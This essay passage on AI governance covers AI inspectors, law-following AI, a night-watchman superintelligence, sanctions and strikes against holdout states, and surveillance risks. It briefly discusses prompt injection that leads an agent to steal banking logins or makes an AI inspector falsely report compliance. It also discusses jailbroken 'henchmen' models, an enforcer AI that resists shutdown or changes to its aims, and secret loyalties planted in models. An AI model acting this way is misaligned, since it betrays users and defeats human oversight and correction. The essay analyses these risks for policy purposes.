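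These methods work better together. Random human review can show whether the AI is staying within its mandate, and rival systems can direct reviewers to difficult cases. The government still has to accept that some mistakes will be missed, so people need a quick way to appeal and should not have to pay a disputed penalty while they wait.

### An inspector that forgets what it reads

AI could also make inspection less intrusive. A firm could let an AI inspector read its confidential records on a machine like the sealed computers proposed for data centres. The machine would report to the state only whether the firm complies, then delete the records. Because a human inspector cannot forget a customer's illness or a competitor's prices, the AI inspector could read far more than the firm would show a person.

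However, a one-word verdict is hard to challenge. A firm facing a fine needs to know which decision broke the rule and why, so the AI inspector would have to give the evidence to the firm and, if the firm appealed, to a court. It would therefore protect the privacy of the firms it cleared more than that of the firms it found in violation.

Firms could also try to manipulate an AI inspector. Tech Policy Press describes a case in which hidden text on a webpage directed an AI agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details. A firm could similarly hide an instruction in its personnel files for the inspector to report compliance. If every inspector were a copy of the same model, an instruction that fooled one could fool them all, and firms could sell it to each other. Human inspectors can also be bribed or deceived, but what works on one may fail on another.

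Inspection by AI may make firms' records less honest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that when authoritarian governments use AI to monitor a fearful public, the AI learns from evasive and manipulated signals. Managers who know that an AI inspector will read their notes may likewise start to write what they think will satisfy it. The inspectorate could respond by using several models, not announcing which one it will use, and having people visit some of the firms that have passed.

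### AI that refuses unlawful work

Enforcement would need fewer inspectors if AI systems refused to break the law. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their users. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. Since AI models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, nobody would have to translate each law into computer code.

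The article considers the case for requiring AI to follow the law strongest for AI that does government work, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. A government staffed by AI systems that obey orders regardless of the law might also carry out unlawful orders that human employees would refuse. Public agencies could be required to show that an AI system follows the law before they use it. For less dangerous uses, fines and liability might be enough.

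Under a limit on delegation, the benefits agency's AI would not deny a claim unless a caseworker had reviewed the decision. An inspectorate could test the product before the agency bought it instead of searching through files afterwards. But the AI could not check whether the caseworker had really considered the file unless it also monitored her. A firm could avoid the restriction by downloading a model that someone had altered to stop it declining requests, and the article expects a market for such "henchmen".

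It also leaves open which laws an AI agent should follow, and whether it should sometimes take an action that may be illegal. In the Robodebt case, legal advice in 2014 cast doubt on income averaging, but advice in 2017 supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the later advice was incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it. A law-following AI that relied on the agency's latest legal advice would probably have kept sending demands. One that relied on its own judgement might have stopped them, but that would have meant overruling the government's lawyers. Few governments would give software that power in every case. They could instead require it to refer serious doubts to a court and pause the affected decisions until the court ruled.

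### A superintelligent night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) act as a very powerful enforcer with a small mandate. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The ASI would prevent invasions, large-scale biological attacks and the creation of rival superintelligences that threatened its ability to keep the peace. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. National governments would still handle ordinary crimes and disputes.

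The major powers would first negotiate a detailed description of the AI system's duties, then check that its makers had trained it to follow that description and had not built in a secret way to control it. The author, who works on AI alignment, assumes that researchers have basically solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. This is a large assumption because developers' oversight of their own models is still imperfect.

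This night watchman would not enforce a limit on delegation. One commenter listed gradual disempowerment among the catastrophes that could still happen under it, but suggested that enforced peace might ease the economic competition between states that drives delegation. A broader mandate could cover hiring and benefits, but it would require more than minimal surveillance because the system would have to look inside millions of offices.

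The mandate would also reflect the interests of whoever negotiated it. The author accepts that China might demand an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, and considers this compromise sad but perhaps necessary. Another commenter pointed out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found suitable ones, but thought an AI enforcer might still have an important advantage if it could be relied on not to use its surveillance for other purposes.

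To limit the damage from mistakes, the proposal suggests having one system choose an action, another check that the mandate allows it and a third carry it out. This would help little if all three were copies of one model with the same fault. The United States and China could instead build separate night watchmen to oversee each other, but someone would then have to settle their disputes.

Correcting a faulty mandate could be even harder. The night watchman would resist attempts to change its aims or shut it down unless people followed a procedure agreed in advance. The author suggests requiring a consensus of the major powers, which would protect the system from being seized by one government but would also let any major power that benefited from the fault block its repair.

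## Enforcing against states that refuse: one dominant power or a shared body

Without a night watchman, governments would themselves have to deal with holdouts, states that refuse to join an agreement or to obey it. One holdout can undo the restraint of everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

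A limit on delegation has the same weakness, because countries face the same competitive pressure as firms. If one country lets AI run its factories and ministries, neighbours that keep people in charge are at a growing disadvantage.

### From a complaint to an air strike

A government that wants to change a holdout's behaviour can escalate from complaints to bombing. The later steps generally require more precise knowledge of the target.

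| Step | Effect on the holdout | What the enforcer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic complaint | It has to explain itself | That something looks wrong |
| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Trade, money and travel become harder to get | Which companies, banks and officials matter |
| Chip embargo | It has to make its own chips or smuggle them | The supply routes, including resellers in other countries |
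| Cyber sabotage | Machines fail or training goes wrong | What hardware and software the project uses, and a way in |
| Seizure or air strike | It loses the site | Where the site is, what is inside and whether copies exist elsewhere |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the governing council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, and can call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions" against anyone building superintelligence, including countries that never signed. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

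The draft attaches conditions to such attacks. The attacker needs credible evidence and, except in emergencies, must try other means first. It must publish a statement that names its targets and says what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. The attacker does not need the council's permission, because the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

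Milder measures often fail against a determined state. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips. A large economy can evidently replace some of what an embargo takes away, though one phone chip does not prove that the controls failed to slow China down. North Korea, which is much poorer, left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), tested a bomb in 2006 and carried on with its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

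### Large sites and whole economies

Force works best against a programme that depends on a few large sites. The draft treaty makes members gather their chips in declared facilities partly because other countries can watch these sites more easily and strike them in a crisis.

Delegated decisions offer no comparable target. Suppose a holdout's firms and agencies let AI make 10 million decisions a day, each about as large as a benefits claim. At a tenth of their theoretical speed, 16 H100 chips can process about 69,000 such claims a day, so the country would need about 145 groups of 16. These would cost about $73 million at 2025 prices and fit in 145 ordinary buildings. An attacker who found and destroyed half of them would halve the country's capacity only until the country replaced them, and would also stop any lawful work those chips were doing.

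The harm from delegation also builds up slowly. A ministry that lets AI control its budget may do a little damage every year, and few governments would start a war over that. A dangerous training run, by contrast, could justify acting in a hurry because it might finish next month.

Tariffs are a better fit, because they can offset the cost advantage of delegation without anyone having to find out which decisions were delegated. If delegation lets a holdout make for $80 what costs $100 elsewhere, a 25% tariff closes the gap. Customs officers would only need a rough estimate of the average saving. The tariff would unfairly penalize exporters that kept people in charge, unless they could prove they had done so. It would also do nothing about the holdout's sales in other countries or delegation in its army.

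Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute's essay, recommends rules for armies that each side has its own reason to follow. He argues that a military whose systems can escalate without authorisation endangers itself first, so it should want a person to authorise any use of lethal force, whatever its rivals do. This is plausible for missile forces, where a mistake could start a war, but less so for a drone that has lost its radio link, because a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that does not.

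### What force has achieved against nuclear programmes

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq then built a secret uranium enrichment programme, most of which outsiders discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

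In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Less than two weeks earlier, the head of the IAEA had told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An American-led team later searched the country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war killed more than 100,000 civilians. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so suspicion was reasonable, but the inspectors' latest evidence was better than the intelligence that governments used to justify the war.

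In 2010 Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. American aircraft joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

American assessments of the damage differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites, a leaked early assessment by military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment machines, but Iran then restricted inspections, and in November 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to the uranium.

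They did not end the conflict either. Another war with Iran delayed Trump's trip to Beijing from April to May 2026, according to *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*.

These cases suggest that force can delay a programme but may also make a government more determined and lead it to continue the work in secret. An AI developer could recover faster than Iraq or Iran if it had saved copies of its model's weights, which fit on a portable drive and are much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium.

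### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might achieve more than sabotage itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might covertly spoil its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The three argue that the leading powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

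According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI and at two research organisations, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object that rivals may be unable to see what a project is doing, that nobody has defined which projects would provoke an attack, and that an attack could escalate. They also think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold. Supporters answer that the threat of attack could help bring about cooperation and verification.

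A saboteur usually wants the damage to look like an accident, to avoid retaliation. But a government that thinks its training run failed because of a software bug will fix the bug and try again. To deter the government, the saboteur has to reveal the sabotage, or at least let the government guess.

The threat would have little effect on delegation. A rival could ruin a year-long training run by inserting one well-placed error, but a benefits agency whose software failed could reload it the next morning.

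### Who decides that a state has broken the rules?

Someone has to judge whether a state is violating an agreement, choose the response and carry it out. This could be one dominant power, a pair of powers, or a body in which many countries have a say.

| | One dominant power | Two powers | Multilateral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days | Days if they agree, otherwise no joint action | Months or years |
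| **Information** | Whatever passes through its own companies and networks, plus its spies | Two intelligence services and access to each other's sites | Members' declarations, inspections and borrowed intelligence |
| **Legitimacy** | Low outside its own borders | Higher, but most countries have no vote | Highest |
| **Likely abuse** | It uses the power for unrelated aims and exempts itself | The two excuse each other or bully everyone else | A powerful member protects itself or an ally |

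The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a dominant power can do this in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks that carry money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

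Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It gave Washington both information and a way to punish. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to look for terrorists' payments. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

The United States has similar power over AI through its chip designers and model providers. When it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company disabled its best model worldwide within days. To enforce a limit on delegation, the United States could order providers to stop serving a country that refused, but nobody could make the United States obey the same limit. As with firms, each use of this power would push other countries towards running downloaded models on their own chips.

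### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the decisive votes to the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council. The council can later admit others. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. In urgent cases, the head of that body can tighten the limits on training or research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

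This arrangement could work quickly against a smaller country that both powers distrusted, but it is weakest when one of the two is the suspect. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States could block both an inspection of an American site and a finding that it had broken the treaty. China would then have to accept the violation or attack on its own authority. If China attacked, it could veto a finding that the attack had been unjustified.

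Other members would have to trust two governments that could amend the treaty without them, because amendments need only the council's consensus. Leaving would also be hard. A state must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it could still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues want the stricter terms because North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT showed how easily a state can leave and go on building weapons.

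A small country might join anyway, because non-members could not lawfully own large groups of AI chips and members could keep using existing AI under supervision. This incentive is considerable, but the small country had no part in negotiating the agreement that creates it.

### The threat to destroy each other's chips

Plan A relies on a more drastic threat between the same two powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, described the threat in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other built after the deal. Chips could be made to stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival government. In case someone hacked the codes, the United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, within reach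 of the rival's troops. Kokotajlo expects that the staff of a site under attack would destroy the chips themselves to stop the attackers from taking them.

The aim is to put both countries back where they were if the deal collapses. Otherwise the chips they had accumulated during years of restraint would make the next race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the planners' own estimate that ten times as many chips would make the final sprint to superintelligence about five times as fast. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power, and the sprint would be 25 times as fast. By 2040 it would have 10,000 times as much, and the sprint would be about 600 times as fast, so one that would once have lasted a year would take less than a day.

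Neither government could use such a threat in an ordinary dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, which Chinese regulators find acceptable and American regulators want to ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China accepts a ban that binds both countries. The critic compares this to holding a Cuban missile crisis on a regular schedule. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

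One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. He thought that open research and the mutual threat would be significantly better than the present situation even without such a structure. In the interview, Kokotajlo said that governments would handle lesser disputes through normal diplomacy. A worried government might impose tariffs or leave its rival out of the next Olympics.

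The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would also make governments less willing to sign. A country that depended less on chips than its rival might gain by destroying everyone's chips, and an unstable leader might do it for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would depend on experts, who often disagree.

Designing a procedure would be hard, as the critic admits, because a tiebreaker that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing. But the two governments could agree in advance to stop disputed work for, say, 90 days while a joint panel examined it. That would give them a step to take before making threats, though it would not force a settlement.

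Forethought's main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Here the same fear would protect the country that broke the deal, because anyone who destroyed its chips would lose their own. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because the plan projects that in 2040 it will have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries were left with just the chips they keep in storage.

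Suppose, for illustration, that mutual destruction would cost the victim of a violation $5 trillion, and that falling under a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as losing $100 trillion. If destruction would reliably prevent that outcome, the victim should choose it only if it thinks the outcome is otherwise more than 5% likely. The threat would therefore not be credible against violations that looked less dangerous, and a rival could get away with them.

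Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He describes a case where the United States goes ahead because its companies say they have solved the safety problems, and other countries are not frightened enough to stop it. He thinks even this would be safer than an uncontrolled race, since everyone would have had years to examine the evidence. He intends the threat only for extreme dangers. It could not enforce a limit on delegation, because no government would wreck its own economy to punish a rival for automating some benefits offices.

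Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would give AI one of the decisions that a limit on delegation should most clearly keep with people. Forethought also suggests stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly, so that there would be less to destroy. Kokotajlo called a similar idea reasonable but pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

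### A shared body: the Baruch Plan and the nuclear inspectors

Governments tried to create a much stronger shared body at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the supply of uranium. The authority would license and inspect everything else. Violators were sure to be punished under the plan, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

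The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all bombs first, set up controls later and keep the veto. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and give up its secret bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Soviet leaders also expected American allies to outvote them in any shared body. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet cooperation the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

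An AI agreement would face the same argument over who gives up an advantage first. One of Plan A's authors accepts that a country falling behind has more reason than the leader to want a deal. His critic doubts that China will feel it is falling behind, because its AI models trailed American ones by only about eight months and it leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots.

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, received much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. It monitors declared nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It relies partly on intelligence from its members to find undeclared sites, as it did with Iran's hidden enrichment and North Korea's plutonium. It cannot punish anyone, so if its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

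Enforcement through the Security Council is slow. Exiles revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the council did not impose sanctions on Iran until December 2006. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented members of the UN Security Council from using a veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could only block that vote, which would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that restrictions on chip sales began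 automatically after a complaint and ended only by agreement. It would need a penalty for false complaints, or states could use them to damage a rival's trade.

A shared body might also be able to disable chips itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that could shut down large groups of chips, remotely or automatically, once they passed a set limit. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would require several countries' approval to keep new chips running. Such locks would be less violent than bombing, and no single government could use them to blackmail another, but they would not affect chips already in use.

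A shared body's main advantage in enforcing a limit on delegation is that states may find its inspectors easier to accept. A government would probably rather let neutral officials test a random sample of 300 of its firms than let a rival's officials do it. The body could also include places that ordinary treaties leave out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

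### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed mainly to talk. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They launched it at a summit in Washington in September, using the term "super intelligence" for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

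At the same summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but reports that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The summit left the countries' competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

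Trump and Xi came closest to limiting the delegation of military decisions to AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one official's account rather than a published text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

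Nothing announced so far creates an inspector or a penalty, or limits delegation outside the military. The military understanding has the same weakness as a sign-off rule, because an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds still counts as "involved" in the decision. Amir's version would require the person who authorises lethal force to have enough time and information to decide. A written agreement would have to define how much of each is enough, and each country would need a way to check the other's command posts, which neither is likely to open.

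## Whether enforcement itself concentrates power

Any body strong enough to stop ministries and armies from handing decisions to AI would itself be powerful. An inspectorate that enforced a limit on delegation would hold records of how firms, and perhaps individuals, make decisions. It could fine them, cut off their AI or send in the police. It would probably also be allowed to use AI in ways the law forbade to everyone else. These records and powers would help to enforce the limit, but they would also help a government stay in power against the public's wishes.

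### How an inspectorate could turn on the opposition

Suppose the inspectorate's software reads office workers' conversations with AI to find unlawful hiring decisions. Two years later a rail strike begins, and a minister asks which employees used AI to plan it. The records already exist, so the search takes minutes. The inspectorate then suspends the union's AI account while it investigates a suspected breach. The union has to write its leaflets and legal claims without AI, while the ministry keeps using its own AI, which is exempt.

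The tools that allowed this abuse would also make it harder for voters to throw out the government responsible. The opposition party would be using the same AI services to plan its campaign, so the inspectorate could read its plans and suspend its account too.

This can happen even if nobody intends it when the inspectorate opens. Officials often find new uses for a power after they get it, a tendency known as mission creep. An exemption for security services is also easy to foresee, because governments rarely bind their own. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

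### Cameras for everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting such powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless that civilisation has much stronger government than today's. He imagines a city-destroying bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use it and could not be deterred, the police would have to stop about 8,000 people worldwide before they attacked.

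Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world economic output. It might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

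He does not recommend building it, and does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and that keeping one on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism". But he points out that nobody could build it in the few days a sudden threat might allow. A careful project begun in calm times might also forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

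Bostrom's reasoning gives little support for using similar surveillance to enforce a limit on delegation. It supports being able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and few people strongly condemn a shop for letting AI set its prices. When harm builds up from many small contributions, as with carbon emissions, he thinks a state can usually punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Delegation builds up in the same way, although it is harder to observe than pollution.

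### Would a lasting limit need a world police state?

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that people who want a world government to prevent disasters could bring about something worse than most of those disasters. In a chapter called *The Totalitarian Threat*, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this is guesswork. In his summary, *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao died. A world government, however, would have no foreign rivals to expose its failures.

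80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a stable totalitarian regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and political change. No past regime has come close to doing all of this. A worldwide enforcer of AI rules could make it easier to dominate a large part of the world, because governments would already have agreed to obey the enforcer.

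In 2023 two researchers applied this worry to proposals for an indefinite pause in AI development. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that maintaining such a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because any country that abandoned it could become enormously rich. Governments have not eliminated even tax havens, which offer much smaller gains.

Barnett also expected the pause to become harder to enforce every year. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about seven to ten years. He cited an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends held, the cost of training would return to its pre-ban level in about two years. To stop that, governments would have to police research and the exchange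 of ideas.

He called this conclusion uncertain, and said he would prefer even a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. Nora Belrose was more firmly opposed. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely to succeed and that, even if it did, it would not be worth the added risk of permanent tyranny.

Robin Hanson's *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) makes a similar argument. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, though the figure could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $1 million today will cost $1,000 in three years. To keep controlling the same abilities, a regulator would have to watch more firms and more kinds of chip each year. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, it might end up regulating most computing. It would also need power over many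 countries, but most global regulators can only criticize.

One of Hanson's readers objected that governments have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. Hanson answered that far fewer people could make those weapons or get the materials, and that this had stayed true for a long time. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, so he has less reason to accept the risks of a pause than most of its supporters do.

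These arguments concern the development of AI, where one secret project might be enough to cause a disaster. A limit on delegation can work despite some cheating, as the market-share model showed, so enforcers do not have to catch everyone. But it covers far more people than a limit on development. Hanson fears a regulator that would expand until it supervised most users of software, and a strict limit on delegation would require supervising them from the start.

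A government whose limit was failing might turn to harsher methods or give up. One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. American history supports both views, since the country repealed Prohibition after less than fourteen years but kept adding powers to the war on drugs.

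Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks a halt in AI development would be unlikely to last extremely long. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument is persuasive if voters remain free to change their minds, but Barnett and Belrose fear a government that voters can no longer remove.

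### What officials did with earlier powers

An ordinary American search warrant requires officers to tell the owner about the search when they carry it out. A delayed-notice warrant lets them enter, look around and tell the owner weeks later. Some courts already allowed this, but Congress wrote it into national law in the Patriot Act, enacted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. In the 2013 fiscal year, courts reported 11,129 requests for such warrants or for extensions of them. Drug cases accounted for 9,401 (84%) and terrorism cases for 51 (less than 0.5%).

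This is good evidence that a power can spread far beyond the emergency that produced it, but weaker evidence of abuse, because Congress had not restricted the warrants to terrorism and a judge had to approve each one. The wording of a law limiting delegation therefore matters. If it lets inspectors read AI records for "any offence", drug cases will probably soon outnumber cases of unlawful delegation.

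In Britain, Parliament partly reversed a case of mission creep. A 2000 law regulated covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used it to follow a family for about three weeks, because officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Parliament then required councils to get a magistrate's approval and, with a few exceptions, limited their covert surveillance to more serious crimes. The correction took about four years, and it depended on the family learning that the council had followed them.

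### How surveillance weakens opposition

The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control protest by comparing local governments' purchases of the technology with reports of unrest. Local police bought more after unrest, but that might only show that worried officials buy cameras. To test whether the cameras reduced unrest, they used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

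The weather is outside officials' control, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities. But places that bought cameras may also have strengthened their police in other ways, and the study relied on media reports, which may miss some protests. China has no independent courts or free press to restrain the police, so the effect could be smaller in a democracy. The companies that won police contracts went on to develop more software for private customers as well, which gives an industry a reason to support more surveillance.

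Surveillance can also weaken people's ability to organise long after it ends. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in a population of 16 million, together about one for every 60 people. The number of informers varied between districts, partly because each district's office ran its own network. The economist Andreas Lichter and colleagues (2021) compared otherwise similar places on either side of district borders. Where there had been more informers, people still trusted each other and public institutions less after German reunification, and had lower incomes and higher unemployment. People who distrust their neighbours are less likely to join them in a party or a union, so a later government would face weaker opposition even if it shut down the surveillance system.

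The Stasi needed all those people to listen to the tapes and read the reports. Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that AI removes this limit on surveillance. Ball helped report Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which was collecting more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked what the mass collection had achieved, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Current AI models could search such data as it arrived. At Bostrom's price of $140 a person, monitoring 16 million people would cost about $2.2 billion a year. Paying the Stasi's full-time staff an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $2.7 billion, before payments to informers.

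### Governing without people who can refuse

The East German and Soviet governments knew a great deal about their opponents, but they still needed people to act on the information. East Germany's surveillance did not save its government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed within days.

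In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would not detect. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup or attack an opponent's computers.

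The more people an unlawful order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and tell the public. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, that chance rises to 77%. Real officials influence each other, and many have obeyed terrible orders, so a large staff offers less protection than the 0.6% figure suggests, though still more than an AI system that never refuses.

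Nobody can test this argument the way Beraja and colleagues tested facial recognition, because no state has yet fully built the systems it concerns. It applies most to an inspectorate that runs on AI and is exempt from the limit. Such a body might be the only one in the country that could lawfully use AI to choose suspects, read their messages and order arrests. A limit on delegation would reduce the danger if it also required people to make those decisions inside the inspectorate, though the inspectorate would then work more slowly.

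### What happens without a limit

Governments could acquire most of these powers anyway. Ball imagines American federal agents using AI to identify protesters from data they can legally buy, and to run hundreds of fake accounts that join the protesters' private chat groups. This would not require a new AI inspectorate. The competition between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also push armies and police forces to automate, even if nobody was planning a coup, and so to depend less on people who can refuse orders.

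Supporters of AI regulation argue that an unregulated race would concentrate power more than enforcement would. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how this might happen. One company wins the race and collects much of the money that now goes to workers. Its government then takes control of it, forms an alliance with it or loses power to it. Ordinary people don't have much say in any of these cases.

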